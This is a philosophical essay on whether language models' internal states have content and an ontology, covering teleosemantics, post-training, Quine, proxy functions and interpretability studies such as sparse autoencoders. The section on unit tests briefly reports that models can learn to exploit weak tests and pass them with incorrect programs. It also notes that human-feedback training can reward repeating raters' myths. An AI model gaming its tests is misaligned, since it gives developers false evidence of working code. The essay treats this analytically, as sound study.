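In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), Jumbly Grindrod objects that post-training is too marginal to determine whether a model has meaning, since it isn't the main reason models are so impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that being impressive and having meaning are separate matters. Simple animals can have states with content, and a complex system could produce impressive output without such states. Their answer is fair because a small change to a system can introduce a new standard of success.

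A more serious difficulty is that raters reward what they believe is accurate. If most raters accept a popular myth, training strengthens whatever makes the model repeat it. The model's states could therefore have the function of tracking the facts or of tracking what raters approve of. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (*Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, 2025), a common method, adds another step between the facts and the reward, because the language model trains to get high scores from a second model that has learned to predict the raters' preferences.

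Coelho Mollo and Millière regard general worries about the determinacy of content as misguided when theories of content are treated as scientific explanations. But in this case the two descriptions lead to different predictions. On questions that raters usually get wrong, a state that tracks the facts should vary with the correct answer, while one that tracks approval should vary with the raters' mistaken answer. Researchers would have to find out which of these states post-training strengthened.

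The argument also depends on how much post-training changes inside a model. If Schüle is right that it changes little, post-training may have selected ways of using the model's representations without giving them new functions.

### The argument from pretraining

Coelho Mollo and Millière are more tentative about models trained only to predict text. They add selected function to the argument from compression. Descriptions far outnumber the situations they describe, so training should favour states that track what descriptions of the same situation have in common.

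The descriptions may still agree because their writers share a belief, whether or not that belief is true. The argument is stronger for subjects in which the facts strictly determine the text.

Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without the rules or a picture of the board. A probe could still read the position of the pieces from its activations. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues found directions in the activations that marked each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. When they changed a square from "yours" to "mine" in the activations, the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that training selected these states because they tracked the board, and that the states are therefore correct or incorrect depending on the actual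 position.

The Othello result is good evidence that predicting text can produce states whose function goes beyond recording which tokens occur together. It is less clear how much it shows about representing the world outside text. The list of moves fully determines an Othello position, and a computer can generate such lists without a physical board. The model's state may be about a position in an abstract game, whereas a state about Poland requires a connection to the actual country. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves expect pretraining to produce states about the world only in limited domains.

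They also suggest that a prompt can set a task of its own. In a study by Patel and Pavlick, prompts paired colour terms with numerical colour codes, and the model had to give the code for a new term. An answer was right only if it matched the colour. According to one theory of how models learn from examples in a prompt, the model does something like optimisation as it reads them. If so, some selection of activations could happen without any change to the weights. That theory is disputed, so the idea adds only modest support.

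### Proof checkers, unit tests and tools

The philosophical debate has mostly been about human feedback, but developers now also train models on tasks that a computer can check. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model tries to answer a question, a program checks the answer, and training makes successful attempts more probable. Training maximises

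average of verify(y, y\*) − βD

where y is the model's answer and y\* is the reference that the program uses to check it. D measures how far the model has moved from an earlier version of itself, and β sets the penalty for moving further. If two of a model's eight attempts at a proof pass the check, for instance, training strengthens whatever led to those two.

Automatic checks take the rater's opinion out of the reward, but they don't all connect a model to the same things:

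| Check | What decides success | What a state might track instead |
|---|---|---|
| Human preference | Which answer a rater prefers | What raters tend to approve of |
| Database lookup | Whether the answer matches an entry | What the database contains, including its errors |
| Proof checker | Whether the proof follows the rules | Which strings the checker accepts |
| Unit tests | What a program does on certain inputs | Weaknesses in the tests |

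A proof checker is a demanding standard because a sound one rejects every invalid proof, however persuasively it is written. An internal state that helps the model pass may therefore have the function of tracking what follows from what. But this standard is purely formal, so it can't give the model's state for Poland the function of tracking Poland.

Unit tests check what a program does when a computer runs it, which is something outside the text. A state that helps a model predict that a loop will never end could have the function of tracking the program's behaviour. But *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* warns that a model can learn to exploit weak tests and pass them with an incorrect program. If training strengthened a state because it helped the model exploit a test, then training selected the state for exploiting the test. Two models with the same scores could therefore have states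 with different functions.

When a model uses tools, it matters whether it learns from the results. Coelho Mollo and Millière make this distinction for robots. In a system called SayCan, a language model breaks instructions into steps for a robot, but it gets no further training on whether the robot succeeds, so they conclude that the robot's body adds nothing to the content of the language model's states. Newer vision-language-action models do train on combinations of images, instructions and movements, so training can select states because they help the robot change things in the world.

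Likewise, connecting a finished model to a search engine gives it new information but doesn't give its states new functions. But if developers train the model by rewarding it for finding and repairing a broken file, training can select states that track whether the file is really broken, because the reward depends on the file itself, even though the model receives only text about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that in such a system, it may be unclear whether the content belongs to the model, to one of its modules or to the whole arrangement of model, memory and tools.

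Butlin's doubt about next-token prediction therefore applies less to models trained on checked results. But functions belong to particular states, so training on proofs and programs may give some of a model's states new functions without affecting the states it uses for coconuts or capitals.

### Identical copies

Søgaard argues that a theory based on training history has absurd consequences. Suppose that a pretrained model, A, is already so good at conversation that fine-tuning leaves its weights unchanged and produces a chatbot, B, that is identical to A. If only chatbots have referential semantics, B has it and A lacks it. If people then uploaded both models and made copies of the copies, some copies would have referential semantics and others wouldn't, although all their weights would be identical.

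In a second case, two companies train copies of the same model, one to avoid sexism and the other to be socialist, but by coincidence both copies end up with the same weights. Søgaard asks whether identical sentences from the two models would mean different things. If someone replies that the outside influences were too weak to matter, Søgaard says there must be a threshold, so that one model could have semantics while another lacked it because of a difference in the hundredth decimal place of a single weight.

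Coelho Mollo and Millière accept a similar consequence. They imagine a model that has only been through pretraining but by extraordinary luck has the same weights as one that also went through post-training. In their view, the first model has whatever content its pretraining gave it, but lacks the content that the second gained in post-training. If pretraining can produce some content, then both models have some and the second has more, so there is no contrast like Søgaard's between a chatbot with reference and a base model with none.

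Otherwise identical things also commonly differ because of their histories. Photographs of identical twins can look exactly alike, but each shows the twin who was in front of the camera. If the prints are mixed up, nobody may be able to tell which is which, but they are still photographs of different people, and a copy of either print shows the same twin as the original. It isn't absurd to think that the content of a model's states also depends on their history.

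It is also unclear whether training selected A's weights in Søgaard's first case. Fine-tuning tested the weights and would have changed them if A's answers had been bad. This might count as selection, because natural selection can preserve a trait as well as change it. But it might not, because no worse alternative was present for training to remove. Teleosemanticists would need to specify how much testing it takes to give a state a function.

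A more serious problem for a historical theory is that a difference in content between A and B can't explain any difference in their behaviour, because they do exactly the same thing with every prompt. Teleosemanticists can say that content instead explains why a model has a certain state and why its success is no accident. This might not satisfy Titus's Functioning Criterion, which requires meanings to help explain behaviour.

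### Swampman

The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by chance, producing an exact duplicate of a living person. This duplicate, Swampman, would walk, talk and greet the person's friends, but would have no past. Landau and Keren explain that classical teleosemantics implies that Swampman's states have no content, because nothing selected them. Many people find this hard to believe. Shea accepts that a new Swampman would not immediately have settled content.

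Coelho Mollo and Millière describe the equivalent for language models, a "Swamp LLM" whose random initial weights exactly match those of a fully trained model by an extremely unlikely coincidence. It would answer questions as well as the trained model does. They nevertheless say that its states would be about nothing, because they have neither a causal connection to the world nor a history that makes some outputs successes and others failures. Even a little further training could start to give these states content.

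The two historical views can have different implications for the Swamp LLM before that training. If a user asks it about Peano, the user's use of the name traces back to Peano. Koch suggests that a chatbot could inherit a name's reference from such a message. The word "Peano" in the model's answer might therefore refer to Peano as early as the first conversation, even though the model's internal states would still have no selected function.

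People who think structure or inferential role gives states their content can say the Swamp LLM has content from the start. Søgaard combines internal and external sources of reference, and thinks a model's internal structure is better suited to fixing reference for colours, while chains of use are better suited to fixing it for proper names. On such a view, the Swamp LLM's states could be about red before any of its words referred to Peano.

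Swampman is a stronger objection to teleosemantics about people than about models. We can easily imagine Swampman having experiences and thinking about friends, and it seems wrong to say that his thoughts are about nothing. We have no similarly firm judgment about a file of random numbers that happens to work as a chatbot. The usefulness of its answers doesn't show that they have meaning, since ants could trace a useful sentence by accident.

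The example does limit what experiments on a finished model can establish. Every probe and intervention would give the same result on the Swamp LLM as on the trained model, so these methods can't show on their own that a state has a selected function. Researchers also need evidence from training, which they could get by saving copies of a model at many stages and testing whether a state became more influential *because* it made the model's answers more accurate. Biologists seldom have such a complete record of how an animal's brain evolved.

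## What it would be for a model to have an ontology

Theories of content explain what makes an internal state about Warsaw instead of something else, but not whether a model has an ontology. Having an ontology could mean being committed to the existence of certain things, containing a specification of categories, or distinguishing kinds, individuals and relations in processing.

### Quine's test for commitment

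The standard test for ontological commitment comes from Quine's *On What There Is* (1948). Quine argues that using a name doesn't commit us to the thing named, since otherwise "Pegasus does not exist" would commit us to Pegasus. He removes the name with a technique from Bertrand Russell. We replace "Pegasus" with a description, such as "the winged horse that Bellerophon captured", and then replace the description with the claim that something is a winged horse that Bellerophon captured and nothing else is. We can deny that claim without committing ourselves to any horse.

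Once we have removed all names in this way, only words like "something" and "everything" refer to things, and logicians write these with variables. "Some dogs are white" becomes

∃x (Dog(x) ∧ White(x))

which reads "there is an x such that x is a dog and x is white". A theory is committed to whatever its variables must range over for the theory to be true. Here, x must range over at least one white dog, but it needn't range over whiteness or doghood. "Some zoological species are cross-fertile" does commit us to species, unless we can find a paraphrase that avoids them.

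This test applies to theories, and it is hard to find one in a network. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontological Commitment*, a theory in Quine's sense is a set of interpreted sentences, and sentences without an interpretation have no commitments. The entry also distinguishes a theory's ontological commitments from its ideological commitments, which are roughly the concepts it can express. A direction in activation space that marks unicorns is closer to an ideological commitment. A model needs a feature like this to summarise a fairy tale about unicorns, but having it doesn't commit the model to their existence.

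If we instead treat the sentences a model writes as its theory, that theory will be inconsistent, because a base model will continue an atheist's essay and a believer's prayer equally well. People are committed only to what follows from the theories they *accept*, so we would need to distinguish the sentences a model accepts from those it merely writes. If a model used "There are ghosts" as a premise across many unrelated prompts, we would have some reason to say that it accepts the sentence.

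A researcher could also translate the network's processing into logic. Quine sometimes held that a theory in ordinary language is committed only to what every acceptable paraphrase of it into logic requires. We have no agreed standard for when a translation of activations is acceptable, so the commitments we find may come from the translator's choice of variables.

### What could do a variable's job

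Quine later described variables as contributing cross-reference to a theory. *Quine on Matters Ontological* quotes one of his examples, that a cat that eats a spoiled fish and sickens will avoid fish. Joining an observation about a sick cat to one about a fussy cat doesn't express this, because both have to be about the same cat. The word "it", or a variable, makes clear that they are.

The binding vectors that Feng and Steinhardt found might do something similar in a language model. Suppose a prompt says that the grey cat ate the fish and the black cat ate the chicken. In a simplified version of their account, the activations over the four phrases are

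grey cat: g + b₁, fish: f + b₁

black cat: k + b₂, chicken: c + b₂

where g, f, k and c carry information about each phrase, and the shared b shows which cat goes with which food. To answer "Which cat ate the fish?", the model finds the cat whose b matches that of the fish. If researchers exchange b₁ and b₂ over the two foods, the model should answer "the black cat".

Unlike a feature for cats, which both cats share, this kind of evidence is relevant to individuals. But b₁ functions only partly as a variable. It tracks one cat within one prompt, whereas the variable in "everything that is a cat" ranges over all cats, including ones nobody has mentioned. A better candidate for Quine's test would be a general rule about cats that the model applies to any newly introduced cat using that cat's binding vector.

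### Proxy functions

Quine's later work suggests that finding a complete theory inside a model wouldn't settle which objects the theory is about. The argument uses proxy functions, which Reynolds (1994) explains and criticises in *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference*. A proxy function assigns each object in a theory's domain a proxy, which may be the object itself, and no two objects share a proxy. We then reinterpret every name as referring to the proxy of its usual referent, and every predicate as true of the proxies of the things it was true of.

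For example, take a theory about three cities, and let f map Warsaw to Berlin, Berlin to Paris and Paris to Warsaw:

| Expression | Usual interpretation | Interpretation after applying f |
|---|---|---|
| "Warsaw" | Warsaw | Berlin |
| "Berlin" | Berlin | Paris |
| "Paris" | Paris | Warsaw |
| "is on the Vistula" | true of Warsaw | true of Berlin |
| "is east of" | Warsaw–Berlin, Warsaw–Paris, Berlin–Paris | Berlin–Paris, Berlin–Warsaw, Paris–Warsaw |

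"Warsaw is on the Vistula" is still true, because "Warsaw" now refers to Berlin and "is on the Vistula" is now true of Berlin. "Warsaw is east of Berlin" is now about Berlin and Paris, and that pair is on the new list for "is east of". "Paris is east of Warsaw" is still false. This works for every sentence because the changes to the names and the predicates cancel out. If a name used to refer to a, it now refers to f(a), and the new predicate is true of f(a) exactly when the old one was true of a.

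We can do the same with a model's internal states. Suppose one pattern of activations seems to stand for Warsaw and another for Berlin. If we permute the cities and adjust all the properties and relations to match, the new interpretation fits every probe and intervention as well as the old one. For instance, the experiment that swapped "Texas" for "California" inside Gemma showed how the model's internal states affect one another. A suitable permutation of U.S. states and cities would preserve all of those effects.

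The argument resembles Newman's objection to structural theories of reference, and Søgaard's reply to that objection also applies here. "Is on the Vistula" now picks out Berlin because of a fact about Warsaw, which is not a natural way to classify cities. Quine could agree, since the argument depends only on the claim that no evidence for the theory favours one set of objects over the other.

Reynolds denies that the same evidence supports a sentence and its permuted translation. If Berlin is Warsaw's proxy and we discovered that Berlin had never existed, we would still accept "Warsaw is on the Vistula". But we would reject the permuted translation, "The proxy of Warsaw is something whose original is on the Vistula", because we would think that Warsaw's proxy didn't exist. The permuted translation also implies things that the original doesn't, such as that something is the proxy of Warsaw.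 Reynolds acknowledges that it would have these extra implications even if every object were its own proxy. Quine therefore can't infer his conclusion about reference from evidence about translation, but the mismatch doesn't show that the permuted referents are wrong.

Greimann (2021), in *Ontological Indifference of Theories and Semantic Primacy of Sentences*, objects to a different step, Quine's claim that we can always reformulate a theory so that its truth depends on the proxies and not on the original objects. Greimann argues that such reformulations have hidden commitments that Quine's own test doesn't detect. This is plausible in the example, where we explained the new meaning of "is on the Vistula" by mentioning Warsaw.

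Facts outside the theory can exclude the permutation more directly. If the word "Warsaw" reached the model through a chain of speakers that began with Warsaw, or if training selected a state for tracking Warsaw, that history connects the word or state to Warsaw, not Berlin. A defender of Quine could reinterpret "chain" and "selected" by the same method. Reynolds replies that this could persuade only someone who already regards the permuted interpretation as equally good, which seems right.

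Proxy functions are therefore mainly a problem for the view that a model's internal structure alone determines which objects the model is about. Greimann describes a method of Frank Ramsey's that shows what we can learn from structure alone. We replace a theory's theoretical terms with variables and say only that some things stand in the relations the theory describes. For the three cities, this would be "There are an x, a y and a z such that x is east of y, and y is east of z." Experiments on a model's internals could support a very long sentence of this kind, with even "east of" replaced by a variable. To conclude that x is Warsaw, we also need facts about the model's relation to the world.

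### What counts as a specification

Computer scientists use "ontology" for something that people write. In *Rethinking meaning and ontologies from the perspective of ontological units*, Fabry, Barton and Ethier (2025) trace the most cited definition to Tom Gruber's 1993 work. Studer and colleagues later worded it as "a formal, explicit specification of a shared conceptualization". An ontology is formal and explicit because it sets out concepts and the constraints on their use in a language such as logic, and shared because a group accepts it.

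An early account of conceptualisation, by Genesereth and Nilsson, treats it as a set of objects D together with the relations that hold among them. On this account, if Poland moved its capital to Kraków, our conceptualisation would change, because "capital of" would hold between different things. But we would still mean the same by "capital". In 2009 Nicola Guarino and colleagues therefore defined a conceptualisation as a triple

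C = (D, W, ℜ)

where W is a set of possible worlds and ℜ is a set of functions that give a relation's members in each world. The function for "capital of" gives the pair Warsaw–Poland in the actual world and Kraków–Poland in a world where the capital has moved.

Unlike Quine, Guarino and colleagues use "ontological commitment" to mean an assignment of such functions, and of objects, to the words of a vocabulary. They define an ontology as a logical theory that allows the intended interpretations of the vocabulary and excludes others as far as possible. For example, the axiom "Every capital is a city" excludes interpretations on which "capital" stands for rivers.

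A network contains no such vocabulary or axioms. It might still have a conceptualisation that someone could write down. But Fabry and colleagues report a difficulty, raised by Fabian Neuhaus, that applies even to people. Someone may know that birches and aspens are different trees without being able to tell them apart. That person has two concepts but no function that correctly sorts the trees in every possible world. A model trained on text about both trees could be in the same position.

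Logic alone also doesn't settle what an ontology is about, since two ontologies can have the same logical form and differ only in their labels and explanatory notes. Fabry and colleagues imagine an author who gives an arbitrary identifier, "OID_02", the label "apricot", and a reader who takes the word to cover only ripe apricots. A cluster of activations is like an identifier that nobody has labelled. When researchers extract an ontology from a network, they have to supply the labels and often much else.

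### Extracting a tree of categories

Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Ontological Commitment in Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, extracted categories from CLIP, a family of models trained to give a photo and its caption similar vectors. (They use "ontological commitment" in Guarino's sense.) They began with ten classes from a standard set of images: airplane, ship, car, truck, bird, cat, dog, deer, horse and frog. Their method has three steps:

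1. Feed the model a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a cat", and record its vector.
2. Merge the two closest classes into a group, then keep merging the closest classes or groups until only one is left. The average of a group's vectors represents its parent category.
3. Collect candidate names for each parent from ConceptNet, a public database of common-sense relations, and choose the name whose vector is closest to the average.

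The researchers then classified photos by starting at the top of the tree and moving to the closest branch at each step. They compared this with choosing the closest of the ten classes directly:

| Version of CLIP | Phrase | Correct, choosing directly (%) | Correct, using the tree (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | class name only | 70 | 46 |
| ResNet-50 | "a photo of a" + class name | 69 | 67 |
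| ViT-L/14 | class name only | 91 | 85 |
| ViT-L/14 | "a photo of a" + class name | 95 | 92 |

The tree from the largest model looked sensible, and classification with it was almost as accurate as choosing directly. This is some evidence that the model's vectors group similar things together. One tree from ResNet-50 sorted things first by whether they were vehicles and then by whether they were "meat".

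Much of the result comes from the method. The researchers chose the ten classes, and the procedure always produces a tree, even from ten random vectors. ConceptNet supplied the names of the parents, and the candidates included things that a class has or is made of as well as the kinds it belongs to. Adding "a photo of a" to the phrasing raised the accuracy of ResNet-50's tree by 21 percentage points without changing the network. Keser and colleagues say they hadn't yet cross-validated their results, so some settings may suit these images in particular.

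The tree is also supposed to show which classes include others. "Animal" is a superclass of "cat" because every cat is an animal. The method infers inclusion from closeness, but as the researchers point out, cats and dogs could be close because people photograph both indoors. To find out whether CLIP uses a category of animals, we would need to change the part of the vectors that cats and dogs share and see whether the model then treats both differently.

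In another test, Keser and colleagues added parent categories to the phrases, producing descriptions like "animal, pet, cat". When the categories came from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, the largest model's accuracy fell from 95% to 52%. The researchers take this to suggest that CLIP's knowledge doesn't fit parts of WordNet, since most of the model's errors were on classes whose added parents had technical names such as "non-mammalian vertebrate". But few photo captions contain such terms, so the unusual wording might have caused the drop regardless of what categories the model has.

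### Asking a model for coordinates

Rothenfusser and Blando tried to extract an ontology from GPT-4o-mini by asking it questions. Their "vector ontology" of music had eight dimensions taken from Spotify, including energy, danceability and tempo. They divided each dimension into six ranges, giving 6⁸ or about 1.7 million possible positions. They told the model the ranges and asked it to place 50 genres, using 47 wordings for each, such as "Play me jazz songs".

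The 47 requests for a genre produced only 12.5 different positions on average. Those positions lay 0.156 from their centre, compared with 0.765 for random positions. They also partly matched Spotify's data. The model's centre for a genre was on average 0.46 from Spotify's, compared with 0.66 when the researchers paired centres at random.

The consistency is weak evidence of an ontology because the baseline was random positions. A model that gave the same position for every genre would be perfectly consistent. The match with Spotify is more informative because it shows that the model's answers contain information about how genres differ. But the researchers chose the dimensions and named them in the prompt, so we can't conclude that the model itself organises music by energy and danceability. The method also doesn't examine activations, and Rothenfusser and Blando acknowledge that it is a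 "very indirect" way to study the model's internal picture of the world.

### Individuals and their names

A model whose working ontology includes individuals should distinguish "Georgia" the country from "Georgia" the US state, and treat two names for the same rugby team as equivalent.

Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, tested this with about 160,000 sentences and five models, ranging from GPT-2 to a version of Llama-2 with 13 billion weights. They gave the model each sentence twice in a row and recorded the vector over the second mention of a name, so that the model had already processed the whole context. They scored how well mentions of the same person, place or organisation formed a cluster with few other mentions in it, with 1 as a perfect score.

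The models scored between 0.8 and 0.9 when one name could refer to several things, and between 0.66 and 0.8 when one thing had several names. They did much better than fastText's fixed word vectors. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, the score for ambiguous names rose from 0.38 at the input to 0.87 at layer 8, where the two Georgias had separated. Scores were lower when the names for one thing were very different, with a score of 0.5 for the basketball team Saski Baskonia, also known as Taugrés.

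The method may have increased these scores. Random vectors score highly in spaces with thousands of dimensions, so the researchers reduced the models' vectors to 20 dimensions using linear discriminant analysis, which uses the correct labels to find directions that separate the groups. They processed the fastText vectors in the same way, so the models' advantage over fastText is meaningful. But they generated the random vectors directly in 20 dimensions, so this baseline doesn't show how much separation the labels alone can create, which makes the models' absolute scores harder to interpret.

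Sakata and colleagues also tested whether a model can use these vectors. They inserted the vector for a name such as "San Diego" into a question asking whether an unnamed X referred to San Diego or San Francisco. With vectors from an early layer, Llama-2 chose correctly about 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. It was more accurate for names with better-separated vectors, but the correlation was only 0.18, so separation explains little of the model's success.

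In *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025), Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski asked whether models treat a name of several tokens as a unit. They took the vector at the last token of a name, such as "tower" in "Eiffel tower", and put it into an otherwise empty prompt. They added a second vector, trained to make the model write out the name. The best models reproduced up to 65% of names exactly. For random three-token sequences from the same texts, the best result was 9%.

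The gap suggests that models treat names specially, but it may also reflect frequency. Morand and colleagues found that frequent names were much easier to recover than rare ones, and random sequences are probably rarer than most names. Common phrases that aren't names, such as "on the other hand", would make a better control. The test also required the exact wording, so it counted "New York City" as a mistake for "NYC". It therefore shows that a model can store a name as a unit, but not that it has a single state for the city both names refer to.

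One of their examples comes closer to that. They applied the method to Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, while it processed "The City of Lights iconic landmark". The vectors over "Lights" came to produce "Paris", and those over "landmark" produced "Eiffel Tower" in the last layer, although neither name was in the text. The model had apparently used a description to identify an individual, much as Quine replaced names with descriptions. But this is only one example, and the last layers also help predict the next token, so "Eiffel Tower" may have been the model's prediction of how the text would continue.

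### Kinds and relations

To represent kinds, a model needs more than clusters, because kinds are nested. All birds are animals, but not all animals are birds. Sakata and colleagues cite 2024 work by Park and colleagues as evidence that language models preserve such hierarchies. In outline, Park and colleagues propose that the vector for a narrower kind is the vector for the wider kind plus a difference at right angles to it:

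v(bird) = v(animal) + d, where v(animal) · d = 0

If v(animal) is (3, 0, 0), then v(bird) might be (3, 2, 0) and v(mammal) might be (3, 0, 2). The bird and mammal vectors extend equally far in the animal direction and differ only in the other two. Unlike a simple measure of closeness, this captures the one-way relation between birds and animals.

The right angle can also appear without any knowledge of animals. Suppose that we give 100 words random vectors of length L. In a space with thousands of dimensions, these will be almost at right angles to one another. Let p be the average of all 100 vectors and c the average of any ten of them. Then p · c and p · p are both about L²/100, so

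p · (c − p) ≈ 0

If researchers estimate the vector for a kind by averaging the vectors of its members, the right angle may show only that one word list was part of the other. The same could happen with ten words that have nothing in common, such as "soup" and "Tuesday". A fair test has to compare real kinds with arbitrary lists nested in the same way. Even a result that passes this test may come from word statistics, since *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* traces such geometry to which words appear together. A model could still use a hierarchy it learned this way, but we would need interventions to show that it does.

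For relations, Morand and colleagues trained a linear map to turn a landmark's vector into the vector for its country:

v(country) ≈ W v(landmark) + b

After training on 50 pairs, the map gave the exact name of the country for 74% of the landmarks in the test set. The researchers had kept only facts the model could already state correctly, so the test measured how regularly those facts are arranged in the model. The regularity is real, but the researchers found W and b themselves, and the model may not use any such map. The vector that Merullo and colleagues copied from GPT-2 to produce capitals is better evidence of what a model uses, because GPT-2 computed the vector itself, although the vector often failed to produce the right capital.

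Relations should also attach to individuals. If a model has one state for an organisation and attaches facts to that state, its answers shouldn't depend on which of the organisation's names we use. Sakata and colleagues tested this on Llama-2 with prompts like "X was founded in", using 20 organisations with similar alternative names and 20 with very different ones. On average, a model gave its most common answer for an organisation 71% of the time when the names were similar, but 39% when they were very different. So at least some of what the model has learned seems to be attached to the name rather than the organisation.

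## Whether the categories belong to the model or to the analyst

Most experiments on a model's ontology start from categories researchers already have, such as Keser and colleagues' ten classes or Spotify's dimensions of music. A better test would extract the categories from the activations without a preset list. Sparse autoencoders are the main method for this, and they have produced millions of candidates. Realists think many of these are categories the model uses. Deflationists think they are one of many ways people could describe what the model does.

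### The realist case

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) build much of the realist case on one example. In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied a sparse autoencoder to Claude 3 Sonnet and found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. It activated on phrases like "the colored bridge in SF", mentions of the bridge in other languages, and pictures of it. Its strongest activations were all on the Golden Gate Bridge, so a label like "bridge" or "famous landmark" would have been too broad. When the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

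Other features cover things that people seldom group together. One for transit infrastructure responded to trains, ferries, tunnels and wormholes. Another, which Tarng and colleagues found in 2025, responded to the word "eye" in several languages, to the colon in ":)" and to lines of code that draw eyes. Nobody had set up the method to look for these groups. A realist can say the best explanation is that the model treats the members of each group alike.

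The intervention on the bridge feature set it to ten times its usual maximum, far outside the range the model normally handles. The result shows that the feature can make the model talk about the bridge, but not that the model relies on the feature to recognise the bridge in ordinary text.

### A gloss, a stance and "shards"

Frances Egan doubts that a system itself determines which correspondence explains its success. In her view, a computational theory describes the function that a system computes and how the system computes it. When theorists add that a state represents an edge or a bridge, they give a gloss that connects the computation to a task that interests them. A gloss can be useful or useless, but it doesn't report a further fact about the system. On this view, the facts about Claude would be that certain inputs produce a large number and that raising this number changes the output,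 and "Golden Gate Bridge" would be our summary of those facts.

Daniel Dennett thought that we may attribute beliefs to a system if doing so is a good way to predict what it does. His example was a chess program whose designer said it thought it should get its queen out early. The description fitted the program's play, but no part of the program contained anything like that sentence. A language model's categories might similarly fit its behavior without being written anywhere inside it. On Dennett's view, this wouldn't make them arbitrary, because he proposed in 1991 that a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description of the data than listing every bit. But he also accepted that two quite different patterns might predict a system about equally well, with no further fact about which is correct.

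According to another deflationary argument, models do have features, but those that sparse autoencoders find are abstract features of text rather than features of reality. Things in the world reach a model only in fragments, or "shards". A king, for instance, affects a whole kingdom and has a place in society partly because farmers need protection from bandits, but a corpus contains only scattered traces of this. A model can therefore have a feature for the word "king" or for talk about kings, while the king's actual role leaves faint traces in many places and has no feature of its own.

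The claim that the traces must be scattered is doubtful. If many predictions depend on whether a passage is about a king's authority, a model can compute this once and reuse the result, so training may favor concentrating the traces. The distinction between text and reality is harder to dismiss, but it concerns what the categories refer to, and a model could have categories that are entirely its own even if they sort only text.

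### More features than dimensions

A single number in an activation vector often responds to several unrelated things, which makes a model's categories harder to find than if each number stood for one feature. The usual explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that aren't at right angles to one another.

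Suppose that a model has only two dimensions and three features:

blue = (1, 0), square = (−0.5, 0.87), soup = (−0.5, −0.87)

These directions are 120 degrees apart. To read a feature from a vector, we take the dot product of the vector with the feature's direction and treat negative results as zero.

| Active features | Vector | Dot product with "blue" | With "square" | With "soup" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
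| blue | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| blue and square | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| all three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A single active feature comes through perfectly, but two active features each come through at half strength, and three cancel out. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at once. This is plausible for language, since any given topic, such as soup, is absent from most passages. Interference is also smaller in spaces with thousands of dimensions, because they have room for far more directions that are nearly at right angles.

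Superposition makes a vector ambiguous. We read (0.5, 0.87) as "blue" plus "square", but it could also be a single feature, "blue square", with its own direction. We can't tell which is right from one vector, so researchers look for the set of directions that best describes a very large number of vectors.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder describes an activation vector x with a few dictionary entries and then tries to rebuild x from them, in two steps:

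z = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Dz + b′

The first step computes a strength z for every entry in the dictionary, and ReLU turns negative strengths into zero. The columns of the matrix D are the entries, each a direction in activation space, and x̂ is the rebuilt vector. The dictionary is usually many times larger than the number of dimensions. Training adjusts W, D, b and b′ to minimise

|x − x̂|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

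The first term measures the error in rebuilding x. The second is a penalty that keeps most strengths at zero, and λ sets its size. Some versions, called TopK, instead keep only the k largest strengths. Researchers or a language model then label an entry by looking at the texts that activate it most.

The penalty favours short descriptions, whether or not the model's own processing uses the same units. With λ = 0.1, describing the vector (0.5, 0.87) as "blue" plus "square" incurs a penalty of 0.1 × (1 + 1) = 0.2. A dictionary with an entry for "blue square" can reduce the penalty to 0.1. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give a similar example with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six entries and use two per object, while a larger one might have an entry for each of the nine combinations and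 use one per object.

### The same data with a different seed

If an autoencoder recovers the model's own categories, it should find roughly the same ones each time. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting values. They paired the entries of the two dictionaries to make the pairs as similar as possible. An entry counted as shared if it had the same partner in both the encoding and decoding steps, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (an angle of about 45 degrees or less) in each. This test is fairly lenient, although two random directions would almost never pass it.

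The dictionaries shared only 42% of their 32,768 entries for Pythia-160M, a small open model, and 30% of their 131,072 entries for Llama 3 8B. Even with nine seeds on the smaller model, about 35% of a dictionary's entries appeared in no other dictionary.

Not all the unshared entries were noise. One marked abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted where it would be active with a score of 0.865 out of 1. Its closest match in the other dictionary marked short strings inside longer words. Evidently, a label can fit an entry well even when a second run of the same method finds nothing like it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space but not a complete list of the features a model uses.

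Part of this instability comes from too little training. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared a dictionary for Gemma-2-2B trained on 500 million tokens with others trained on fewer. The one trained on 5 million tokens rebuilt the activations nearly as well, but only 2% of its entries had close matches in the 500-million-token dictionary. With 50 million tokens, 29% did.

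Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give the best realist reply. They trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of the entries reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Removing a number of stable entries damaged the rebuilt activations and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable entries also tended to mark superficial properties. Parts of words were mentioned in 38.9% of their labels, compared with 11.3% for stable entries.

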